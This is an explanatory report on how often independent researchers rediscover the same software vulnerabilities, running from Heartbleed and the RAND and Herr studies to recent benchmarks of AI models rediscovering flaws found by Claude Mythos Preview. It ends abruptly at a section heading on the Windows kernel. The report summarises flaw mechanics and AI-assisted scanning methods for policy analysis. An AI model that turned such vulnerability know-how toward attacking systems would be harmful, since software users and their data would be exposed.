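# Bug rediscovery rates and how long an AI lead in finding software vulnerabilities lasts

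## Software flaws, independent discovery and the defender's head start

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not permit, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities, and some go unnoticed for years. Finding a vulnerability does not remove it, so two people can know about the same flaw without knowing about each other. Security researchers call it a rediscovery, or a collision, when a second party independently finds a vulnerability.

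Rediscovery limits how long a software flaw stays secret. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw to itself for spying is betting that no hostile agency will find it too. A software company that takes three months to fix a flaw is making much the same bet. AI developers began making a similar bet in 2026, when their models started finding serious vulnerabilities by the thousand and the developers had to decide who should get such models first.

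### From discovery to an installed fix

The usual scheme, set out in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, has six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. (CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps the people who find flaws and the companies that make software deal with each other.)

A programming mistake in a web browser may go unnoticed for a while after release. Once someone finds it, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to work on the problem. Users have no fix to install, so an attacker who has a zero-day can expect it to work nearly everywhere the software runs.

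Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet, a period called the embargo. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of AI systems in vulnerability research, that this practice rests on the assumption that discovery is scarce. Ninety days of silence are harmless only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. Embargoes also fail through leaks, which CERT/CC warns become more likely as more people share the secret and have to keep it for longer.

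During the embargo, the maker checks the report, ranks it against other work, then writes and tests a fix. Once the fix is out, the flaw becomes an N-day, a vulnerability whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. Publishing the fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers target everyone who hasn't, because the changed code shows what was wrong with the old code. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public and its installation on users' machines. It can be short for a browser that updates itself, while a forgotten router may never get the fix.

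### Heartbleed

The standard example of rediscovery is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. A minor OpenSSL feature, the heartbeat, lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message, stating its length, and getting the same text back. The code did not compare the stated length with the real one, so a request that overstated its length also returned adjacent data from the server's memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or the site's secret keys.

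An unpaid German graduate student wrote the code containing the Heartbleed flaw in 2011, and a British consultant approved it. Schneier (2014) complained in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies then used the code for free and none took the time to review it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, say the flaw went undiscovered for three years, but it was just over two years from the release of the faulty version in March 2012. Two teams then found it within a fortnight of each other. The dates below come mostly from *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, the fullest study of the episode.

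| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw; Google patches its own servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, learns of it privately and patches |
| 1 April | Google reports the flaw to OpenSSL's developers |
| 2–3 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the flaw and tells Finland's national cyber security center |
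| 6 April | OpenSSL's developers warn several distributors of Linux |
| 7 April | The Finnish center contacts OpenSSL; OpenSSL publishes a fix and an advisory |
| 8 April | Attack attempts are under way, less than 24 hours after publication |

Codenomicon's discovery is probably dated to both 2 and 3 April because of time zones. A mailing-list message from the Finnish center, archived by Openwall (2014), puts the discovery at about 9:30 a.m. on 3 April, when it was still 2 April in California.

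Google's exclusivity window (the time from a vulnerability's first discovery until another party finds or learns of it) lasted about twelve days, if we ignore the companies that were told of the flaw in confidence. OpenSSL's developers, who could fix the flaw for everybody, heard nothing for the first eleven. The window may also have been shorter than twelve days. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before publication, but their traffic records came from only four sites, and a careful spy might have left no trace there.

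According to CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery*, the OpenSSL team thought the second report might mean the first had leaked, so it hurried to disclose Heartbleed. CERT/CC regards this as a failure of coordination, since a calmer response might have meant more fixes were ready at disclosure. The makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, and the network equipment companies Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw when the public did.

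Durumeric and colleagues found that all but five of the hundred most popular sites had patched within a day, and all of the top 500 within two. Patching of less popular sites stalled after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable after almost two months. Nearly 700 different sources had tried to exploit the flaw. OpenSSL released its fix six days after the flaw was reported, but the patch gap lasted months.

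### Why two searches meet, and why they often do not

Two teams found the flaw within twelve days, after it had gone unreported for two years, which looks like more than luck. Mehta has said that he was auditing the code line by line, mainly because two flaws in other encryption software, GoToFail and the GnuTLS bug, had come to light in the preceding weeks. ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files* includes those remarks but describes both teams as fuzzing, that is, bombarding a program with malformed input to see whether it misbehaves. Mehta's own description is the better evidence, and Wheeler, in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, also attributes Google's find to a review of the source code. Codenomicon's engineers were working on a fuzzer and came across the flaw while building a new feature for it. The two teams were therefore examining the same software by quite different methods.

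Shared tools make it even easier for different people to find the same flaw. *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* (Wheeler, 2015) reports that Hanno Böck found Heartbleed again, a year after it became public, with two freely available programs. This was a demonstration, since the flaw was already known, but it suggests that anyone who had run those programs on OpenSSL in the right way could have found it too. Herr and colleagues count two finds made with the same tool as a rediscovery if different parties made them. That seems right here, because attackers can run the tool too.

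In January 2018 the computer industry disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses in processor chips that several groups had found independently within months of each other. *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018), written by one of the researchers pursuing the flaws, suggests that the bug was "ripe" by 2017 because many groups had been building up knowledge of processor security for years, though Fogh calls this explanation speculation.

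The same episode shows how a secret repair can alert outsiders to a flaw. Researchers in Graz, Austria, noticed that developers were working unusually hard to get certain changes into Linux without explaining why. The group concluded that the companies were rushing to block a much larger attack, Taipei Times (2018) reported. They were right, and Jann Horn of Google had already found it. Word then began to reach the press, and the companies moved their announcement up by a week, according to Fortune (2018).

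Whether the Graz group found the flaw independently depends partly on what counts as independent. Nobody told them about it, but people who knew about it had shaped the evidence the group saw. CERT/CC advises software makers to be wary of assuming that discoveries are independent, because finders talk to one another, and a casual remark about having found something interesting in a product can prompt others to look at it. It has also seen finders share a flaw before reporting it so that several of them could claim the reward. Two reports of one flaw are weaker evidence that the flaw is easy to find if one finder had a hint from the other.

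There are good reasons, however, for searches to find different flaws. Flaws differ in difficulty. Searchers also want different things. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency may have the skill to combine several minor flaws into a working attack, whereas a less capable group has to wait for one that is useful by itself. Attention is uneven, as OpenSSL's two quiet years show. Overlap is also less likely when there are many flaws to find. If a program contains a thousand flaws and two people each find ten at random, they will probably have none in common.

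Schneier (2016), in *Simultaneous Discovery of Vulnerabilities*, rejects the randomness assumption. Besides Heartbleed, the essay cites a flaw in the GNU C library, a basic Linux component, which at least two groups found at around the same time after it had been there for seven years. Schneier concludes that the US National Security Agency's notion of NOBUS ("nobody but us"), a flaw that only the agency will find, is not useful. The examples show that discoveries cluster, but they are less useful for estimating how often, since a flaw that only one party ever finds gets no news coverage. Estimating the rate requires counting rediscoveries across a large set of flaws.

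### The race a leading model starts

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human help. It restricted the model to selected partners under a program called Project Glasswing. Such a restriction is meant to give defenders a head start, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers can run the same search. But a flaw remains open to attack until it is fixed, so the head start helps only if fixes reach users before others find the same flaws.

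How that turns out depends on three durations. The time to rediscovery runs from the leading model's discovery of a flaw until someone else finds it. The catch-up lag is the time rivals need to gain the same ability, by building or downloading a comparable model. The third is the time defenders take to write a fix and get it installed. Lbath and colleagues found that freely downloadable models have followed the leading ones within months. They also found that fixes in one large disclosure program have taken a median of three to four months in every year since 2016, not counting the time to install them. Because these durations are so similar, the defenders' success is far from certain.

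Even if others find a flaw before a fix is released, the fix still protects everyone who installs it before an attacker reaches them. OpenSSL's developers had one day's notice of Heartbleed before Codenomicon also found it, and large sites still patched it within hours of the fix's release.

A lead in the ability to find vulnerabilities is different from exclusive knowledge of the ones a model has found, and either can end first. In March 2014, Google had exclusive knowledge of Heartbleed but no significant lead in ability, as Codenomicon soon showed by finding the bug independently.

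An AI model can remain the best at finding vulnerabilities after others have learned about the ones it found. Older tools or a patient human reader will also be able to find some of them, however far behind rival models are. A leak can reveal a vulnerability at any time, and publishing the fix reveals it too.

Exclusive knowledge of a flaw can also outlast the lead in AI capability. A rival that obtains an equally capable model must still point it at the right program, pay for the search and check the results. If the program has many flaws, the search may find different ones.

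For flaws that only the leading model can find, the guaranteed head start is whatever remains of the catch-up lag when the flaw is found. Suppose the lag is eight months, and writing and installing a fix takes five. If defenders find a flaw at the end of the first month, they finish fixing it at the end of the sixth, two months before rivals become able to find it. If they find it at the end of the sixth month, they finish three months after rivals become able to find it. They may still be in time, but only if no rival has found the same flaw by then.

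Developers already disagree about how much to count on a head start. Lbath and colleagues recount that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the kernel's developers now instruct anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", though they don't give a count. A participant in the mailing-list debate over the rule, archived as LKML's *Documentation*, objected that a bug anyone could find may still be one that hardly anyone has found, and that announcing it alerts people who would otherwise have missed it.

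## How often human researchers find the same flaw

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws to report them may do more harm than good. He reasoned that a large program holds so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the one a researcher has just reported, so publishing a fix would mostly tell attackers about flaws they would never have found. He had no direct count of rediscoveries and inferred that they were rare from how slowly the supply of flaws seemed to run down.

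### Counting shared credit

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which name the people who reported each flaw, for flaws with more than one finder. Because people credited for the same flaw may have worked together, Ozment counted a rediscovery only if at least one of them had said, in public or by email, that the discovery was independent. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited somebody, 14 (7.7%) met this standard, and two of those had three separate finders.

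Another 106 flaws carried no credit, presumably because Microsoft's own staff found them or because somebody published them without telling the company first. Including them would lower the rate to about 5%. The other likely errors make the count too low. Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter, and a second report could be recorded only before the fix came out, which was usually within three months.

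Ozment could date the second report for only five of the fourteen rediscovered flaws. Two arrived within about ten days of the first report and one after six weeks. The other two arrived more than a year later, and they counted only because Microsoft took at least a year and a half to fix those flaws. A company that fixed its software faster would have recorded fewer rediscoveries, even if the flaws were just as easy to find.

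Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) studied the Chrome and Firefox browsers' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. They mainly compared the cost of bounties with the cost of hiring security staff, and only a small part of their paper covered rediscovery. Herr and colleagues give the paper's average rediscovery rate for Chrome as 4.6%, with anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, give the paper's range as 2.25% to 5%.

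Little other evidence on rediscovery existed before 2017. A simulation presented in 2015 put the rediscovery rate at 9% for immature software and under 1% for mature software, but Herr and colleagues point out that its makers had published no paper explaining their method or data.

### RAND's private collection

These counts all start from flaws that somebody reported. Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, obtained the records of a group that keeps the flaws it finds instead of reporting them. The group, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity, writes exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Governments use many of its products. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and omit another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

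RAND counted a collision when someone else made public a flaw that BUSBY was keeping secret. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web for signs of it. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who posted it thought it was an ordinary bug.

By March 2016, outsiders had publicly disclosed 75 of the 207 flaws, and BUSBY had published eight itself. RAND counts all 83 in its 14-year collision rate of 40%, but BUSBY's own disclosures are not collisions, so the real rate is nearer 36%. Another 66 flaws were still secret, as far as the analysts could tell. Thirteen were in products whose makers no longer issued fixes, and 21 had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. The analysts could not determine what had happened to the remaining 24.

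BUSBY found some of these flaws in the early 2000s and others after 2010, so outsiders had had only a few years to find the later ones. The 40% figure is therefore also not the chance that a flaw will become public within 14 years. To account for the difference in time, Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to estimate lifetimes when some patients are still alive. They applied it to 127 exploits whose starting date they knew and which were either still secret or public because of an outsider.

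They estimate that a quarter of such flaws become public within 18 months and half within about five years. The estimated average is 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. That average is partly extrapolated, because about half of the 127 flaws were still secret when the study ended. The model used to calculate it assumes that the risk of discovery stays the same as a flaw ages.

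RAND's best-known figure is that others have found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organization that removes published flaws from its stockpile once a year. They calculated the share of the whole stockpile that had become public in each year, and the median was 5.76%. With removal every 90 days, the median was 0.87%.

CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* reported the yearly figure as the chance that someone else will find and disclose a hoarded flaw. It is not, however, the risk facing a flaw that somebody has just found. The stockpile includes flaws that have already lasted for years, flaws in abandoned products and flaws whose fate nobody knew. A table in RAND's appendix gives the risk by age, and it looks quite different:

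| Year after BUSBY found the flaw | Still secret at the start | Became public during the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 127 | 26 |
| Second | 96 | 10 |
| Third | 79 | 8 |
| Fourth | 62 | 5 |
| Fifth | 50 | 6 |

(The middle column shrinks by more than the number of discoveries because the study ended before some flaws reached their next anniversary.)

About 21% of new flaws became public within a year, nearly four times the headline figure, and roughly 10% of those still secret became public in each later year. The 21% is probably somewhat too high. It is based on 127 flaws and leaves out 80 others, which include flaws that disappeared when code was rewritten or that were in abandoned products. Some of those may have stayed secret for years. But even if none of the 80 became public in the first year, the rate would still be 13% (26 of 207).

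The 90-day figure is an even worse guide to the risk during an embargo. Someone who rediscovers a flaw and reports it normally waits for the fix before discussing it publicly, so if the fix takes three months, a rediscovery on the first day appears in RAND's data only after day 90. CyberScoop compared the figure with the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, which makes the risk look misleadingly small.

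RAND also could not detect rediscoveries that stayed private. Ablon told CyberScoop that the study compared the collection only with public disclosures, so a hostile government could have found any of the 66 "living" flaws and kept quiet. Ablon and Bogart mention that researchers may also keep a flaw private, either to save it for a hacking contest with prize money or because they find a particular software maker too troublesome to deal with.

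People in the exploit trade thought rediscovery was rare. One research team told RAND that it happened to their flaws less than once a year, and several interviewees said that most exploits stop working because the code changes. But BUSBY's records show 75 flaws lost because outsiders found them and 21 lost because the code was rewritten. Practitioners' impressions may be unreliable because nobody tells an exploit writer why a flaw has disappeared.

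Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that distinguish long-lived flaws, but found none that were statistically significant. The type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public made no clear difference. But they had only 63 discoveries spread over many categories, so they could easily have missed one. Exploits that used flaws bought from outsiders tended not to last. Seven of the nine became public, after 17 months on average. This may be because at least two parties know about a bought flaw from the start.

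### Criticism of the RAND study

Risk Based Security, which compiles a vulnerability database, criticized the study on Flashpoint's website. It objected that nobody could check results from a closed dataset, and that a collision rate ranging from under 1% to over 40% was hard to believe.

The complaint about secrecy is fair, though RAND could do little about it. The complaint about the range is weaker, because a longer period gives other people more time to find a flaw, so the rate should rise. Ablon and Bogart had warned in their report that anyone can "prove" a high or low rate by choosing the interval.

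The company's best objection is that RAND knew when BUSBY had found each flaw, but probably didn't know when the other party had found it, only when it became public. The other party could have found the flaw months earlier. BUSBY's exclusive knowledge therefore ended sooner than the published lifetimes suggest, even for the flaws that RAND correctly counted as collisions.

The company made its own count from Microsoft's credits to show how much the result depends on the choice of data. It found one flaw credited to nine different finders. It also found that Microsoft had credited one researcher twice for the same flaw, through two companies that buy vulnerabilities. A careless count would treat the two credits as independent discoveries.

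### Duplicates in bug trackers

Herr and colleagues used a more public source, the databases in which software makers log flaws reported to them. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw, even if one of them was the maker's own staff. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

The first version of their paper, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that people independently find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. The October 2017 version covered 2,679 flaws and reported lower rates because it corrected a mistake in the Chrome data.

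They had relied on the label "duplicate" in the database for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Many of the duplicates were flaws that ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, had reported twice. Others were repeat reports from one person. For the revision, they checked the duplicates by hand and counted only flaws with at least two different finders. ClusterFuzz still counts as a finder if an outsider found the flaw too. They also restricted the data to flaws in the stable release, the version that ordinary users get. A similar filter cut the Firefox rate from 17.1% to 14%.

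| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Two-thirds of the flaws come from Chrome, so the overall rediscovery rate of 12.7% mostly reflects that browser. The OpenSSL rate probably depends more on record-keeping than on how often people found the same flaw. For example, Codenomicon also found Heartbleed, but it isn't one of the two rediscoveries counted because OpenSSL's own list credits only Neel Mehta of Google.

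For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year of the first report came in the first month. Someone else had found 6.9% of the Chrome flaws after a month and 10.2% after a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% after a month and 21.9% after a year.

Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so a bug tracker records rediscoveries only between the first report and the fix. If the maker fixes a flaw in six weeks, its record can't show a rediscovery in the third month. The curves level off partly because so few flaws are still open by then, so they don't show that a flaw which survives its first month is fairly safe. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project may need as little as seven days to issue a fix, which leaves hardly any time for a second report.

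Other errors push the rate up. Some bounty hunters submit one flaw under several names, hoping to be paid more than once. Finders also pick up hints from each other. Herr and colleagues cite two well-known researchers who published a series of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, after which others could guess that the scanner was worth examining. RAND's interviewees similarly said that many exploit writers start examining a piece of code once somebody has found a flaw in it.

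The restriction to serious flaws probably lowers the rate. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for others, told Herr and colleagues that its hunters rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in the most severe of its five grades, but 28.1% in the second and 25.8% in the third.

About 20% of the Chrome flaws with a second finder also had a third, and the share was around 30% for Firefox and Android. One flaw in the dataset had eleven duplicate reports. If all Chrome flaws were equally easy to find and stayed open equally long, only about 6% of those with a second finder would have a third by chance. Part of the excess must come from flaws that stayed open longer than most, but much of it probably comes from flaws that are easier to find.

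### Why the two studies disagree

Herr and colleagues reject RAND's conclusion that rediscovery is as low as 6% in a year, and they find the 90-day figure especially hard to accept. Within three months, a second party had found 9.5% of their Chrome flaws and 20.2% of their Android flaws. They attribute most of the disagreement to the data and to what each study measured. RAND measured how often a private collection overlapped with public knowledge, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw.

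Much of the gap exists because the figures measure different things. Herr and colleagues followed each flaw from its first report, whereas RAND's 5.7% covers a stockpile of flaws of all ages. RAND's first-year figure for new flaws is between 13% and 21%, which falls within the 10.8% to 21.9% that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android.

That agreement is partly luck, because the two studies missed different rediscoveries. RAND missed any that stayed secret and recorded the rest late. Herr and colleagues missed any that happened after the fix or that the finder chose not to report. Both studies' figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

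The flaws also differed. Browsers and phones are searched heavily, and their makers pay for reports. BUSBY's collection covered 64 software makers, most with only one or two exploits each, and BUSBY's members chose flaws that would work in an operation. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who search for private use may look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who search in order to publish. Automated testing, for instance, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does.

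Neither study measured how often two secret collections overlap, which is what a government would most like to know before keeping a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart think the overlap could be higher than the rate they found, since rival agencies may use similar techniques, or lower, since an agency with a few flaws in a product has little need to look for more. Herr and colleagues cite a little evidence from a leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools. The leak included five serious flaws, one of which somebody else had already found and used. They rightly warn against drawing conclusions from that one-in-five figure, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

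### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) used rediscovery to estimate how hard security flaws are to find. If many people search the same program, a flaw that several of them find is probably an easy one. The team collected 25,358 reports of security flaws in Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 in Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They counted a duplicate report as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person.

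Their main comparison was between stable releases and development releases, the trial versions that mostly testers and bug hunters use.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with more than one finder | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

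In Chromium, flaws in stable releases were twice as likely to have a second finder as flaws in other releases. Stable releases also had about six and a half times as many outside reporters, and their flaws stayed open about six and a half times as long, which together gave roughly forty times the opportunity for rediscovery. Since the rate only doubled, it is not evidence that flaws in stable releases are easier to find.

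In Firefox, stable releases had more reporters but faster fixes, so the opportunity for rediscovery was about equal, yet flaws in stable releases were rediscovered at a lower rate. The multiplication is crude because it ignores the makers' own staff and treats every reporter as equally active. Still, the results for both browsers support the conclusion of Atefi and colleagues that flaws are harder to find in stable releases. The researchers take this as evidence that finding and fixing flaws hinders attackers, contrary to Rescorla's argument.

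The comparison also shows that a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret by itself. Android's rate was twice Chrome's in Herr and colleagues' data, which could mean that Android's flaws were easier to find, that more people were looking for them, or that Google took longer to fix them. Herr and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility but did not test it.

The rediscovery rate also depends on whether one counts reports or flaws. Atefi and colleagues counted 3,905 duplicate reports and 21,453 original ones in Chromium, or about 18 duplicates per 100 originals. The share of flaws with more than one finder is much lower, partly because a few flaws account for many of the duplicates.

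Rediscovery rates also differ significantly between types of flaw, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. RAND found no such pattern in how long flaws lasted, but it studied only 127 exploits, so the larger dataset deserves more weight.

Atefi and colleagues also found significant differences in the types of flaw that outside bug hunters, software makers' own security teams and attackers tended to find. This supports RAND's suggestion that groups with different aims find different flaws. It also weakens every study that relies on bug trackers, because the trackers mostly show whether another bug hunter found a flaw, while defenders mostly want to know whether an attacker will find it.

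### What carries over to AI searchers

The studies give rediscovery rates per month or per year, but those rates depend on how much people searched, which depended on how many skilled people were available. RAND's interviewees thought there were between 300 and 3,000 of the most skilled researchers. Only about 1,300 outsiders reported any flaw in Chromium's stable releases over the 14 years that Atefi and colleagues studied. Ozment noted in 2005 that statistical models of bug-finding work only if the modeler adjusts calendar time for the number of people testing. So there is little reason to expect the 6.9-year average life, or any of the yearly rates, to hold once a search takes computing time instead of weeks of an expert's work.

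Some of the patterns in which flaws humans find come from rationing skilled researchers' time. Exploit teams tend to stop searching a product once they have a few flaws in it, and bug hunters focus on products that offer bounties. These habits leave a lot of code unsearched, and an operator who can run many cheap AI searches has less reason to follow them. Flaws in obscure products may have lasted for years mainly because no skilled researcher had time to look for them.

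Differences in how hard flaws are to find are more likely to carry over from people to models. Some flaws will be easier than others for any searcher, so searchers should find the easy ones first, leaving the harder ones. But the order may change, since a flaw that is tedious for a person to trace may be easy for a model.

Most of Ozment's explanations for why researchers find the same flaws should apply to AI as well. Researchers use similar tools, and two parties running the same AI model are an extreme case of this. The part of a program that matters for security may also be small. Finally, a newly recognized type of flaw or a newly popular target leads many researchers to look in the same places. In three months of 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in the software libraries that display images.

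It is less clear whether AI systems will differ from one another as human groups do. BUSBY's researchers and the browser bug hunters had different aims and methods, but the human studies cannot show how much of that difference would remain if both groups had a model do the searching.

The same measurement problems will remain. Spies will still keep the flaws they find secret, and bug trackers will still stop recording rediscoveries once a flaw is fixed. The second problem may get worse if AI also helps software makers fix flaws faster, because the trackers could then show a falling rediscovery rate even as searchers find the same flaws sooner.

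## How often AI systems find the same flaw

By late 2026, several teams had tested how much AI systems' findings overlap. In some tests nearly every model found a given flaw, while in others the models reported almost entirely different flaws. Most of this difference comes from the design of the tests. A team can give a model code known to be faulty and check whether it recognizes the problem, or it can let several models search a program freely and compare their reports.

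### Pointing a model at a known flaw

The largest test of recognition is *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. It uses 95 public flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL. For each flaw, the researchers gave ten small, cheap models between one and seven files to examine, but didn't tell them what was wrong. Each model examined the files four times. A larger model then compared the reports with the known flaw, and a report counted only if it had the right code, cause, attack condition and consequence.

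The best of the ten models found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four passes, and six found at least 50. On average, one pass found about two-thirds of what the same model found in four. Together, the models found 85 flaws and missed ten across all passes, including a second set in which they first wrote themselves notes on the code. About twenty flaws were found by all ten models.

The programming language affected the detection rate more than the type of flaw did. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code and 63% of those in PHP, but only 31% of those in C, the main language of operating system kernels.

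HoF-Bench probably makes the models look better at finding flaws than they are. An AI system had already found all 95 flaws in the benchmark, so it leaves out the kind that such systems tend to miss. The flaws are also public, so the models' training data may include descriptions of them. Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for AISLE or had ties to it, advise readers to treat HoF-Bench as a vendor's benchmark.

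In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) reported far lower success rates for six flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, or very probably found, in operating systems and in the video software FFmpeg. Each of three models had three attempts at each flaw, and was again given the file containing it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18 and Kimi K2 in none. All six successes involved the same two flaws. GPT-5.5 also found a third while looking for a different flaw in the same file.

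The models rarely failed to submit a candidate flaw. They submitted 53 in total, but usually settled early on something else in the file that looked suspicious. Some of those candidates may be real flaws, since David and Gervais checked only for matches with the Mythos flaws.

David and Gervais may also have tested older models than they reported. The identifier they list for the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 is dated May 2025 and belongs to Claude Opus 4. If they ran that model, the 1 in 18 result is weak evidence about Anthropic's 2026 models.

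### The dispute over Mythos's showcase flaws

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos featured a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, in which the code copies incoming data into a fixed space without checking that it fits. It also featured a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, which causes trouble only when several unusual conditions coincide. Within days, other companies were trying to find both flaws with publicly available models.

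In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, took the faulty function out of FreeBSD and showed it to eight small or cheap models, with a note on where the function's data came from. All eight spotted the flaw, but only one of eight fully explained a flaw in OpenBSD.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. Three reported a vulnerability every time, and only one never did. A model that gives the same verdict on the faulty and repaired code hasn't really found the flaw, so the eight out of eight result is less impressive than it looks.

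Vidoc, another security company, took a middle course. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model under test receives the whole file and first divides it into short sections. A separate copy of the model then examines each section. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports tests of the same two flaws with a simple prompt, once on the whole file and once on the faulty function alone. Both companies used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their results show how much the narrowing matters:

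| What the model examined | FreeBSD: Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD: GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD: Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in short sections (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The Semgrep rows include answers that gave only part of the cause, as long as the flaw was the model's main finding. Only one of the 16 OpenBSD answers in the bottom row gave the full cause, so that row's result would be much lower under a stricter standard. Vidoc counted a success only if the model reached the same root cause.

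Vidoc tried three other cases. Both models reproduced a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs. At best, they partly reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another encryption library.

### Why knowing where to look raises the score

In a free search, a model must reach the faulty code, recognize the flaw and report it. If it has a 50% chance of reaching the code and, once there, a 40% chance of recognizing and reporting the flaw, its overall chance is 20%. Giving it the right file would remove the first step and double its chance to 40%.

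Narrowing the code also makes the flaw easier to recognize. Semgrep's whole-file test included the faulty function, but Opus 4.6 reported the OpenBSD flaw only when given that function alone. In a whole file, a model can settle on other suspicious code instead, and most of David and Gervais's attempts failed this way. Asking about vulnerabilities in one short function also hints that it has one, so a model can do well by always answering yes.

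Fort's *System Over Model* gives a good reply to the first objection. It describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model separately, so the model never has to decide where to look. Six models each examined the whole FreeBSD file three times and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. In 18 runs on the repaired file, they falsely reported the flaw only once. If a searcher is prepared to scan every file, a test on a single file is a fair guide to what the scan will find in that file.

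Such a searcher still has to sort through the results. Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and had hundreds of reports left even after the scanner's own checks. Closer review of the 30 to 40 most promising found several real bugs. All of Fort's scans and tests cost less than $100 in model fees. An outside user, clearbluejar, tried the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files. According to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) seemed to miss the showcase flaw at first. It turned up when clearbluejar repeated the run, but it was hard to spot among the false alarms.

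Tests that give the model a flaw's location are most relevant when a rival already has a hint. For example, the Graz researchers who noticed unexplained changes to Linux knew roughly where to look, and a model in their position would face a task like HoF-Bench. When a rival has no hint, tests in which the model searches without being given a location are better evidence.

### Seven models search the Windows kernel

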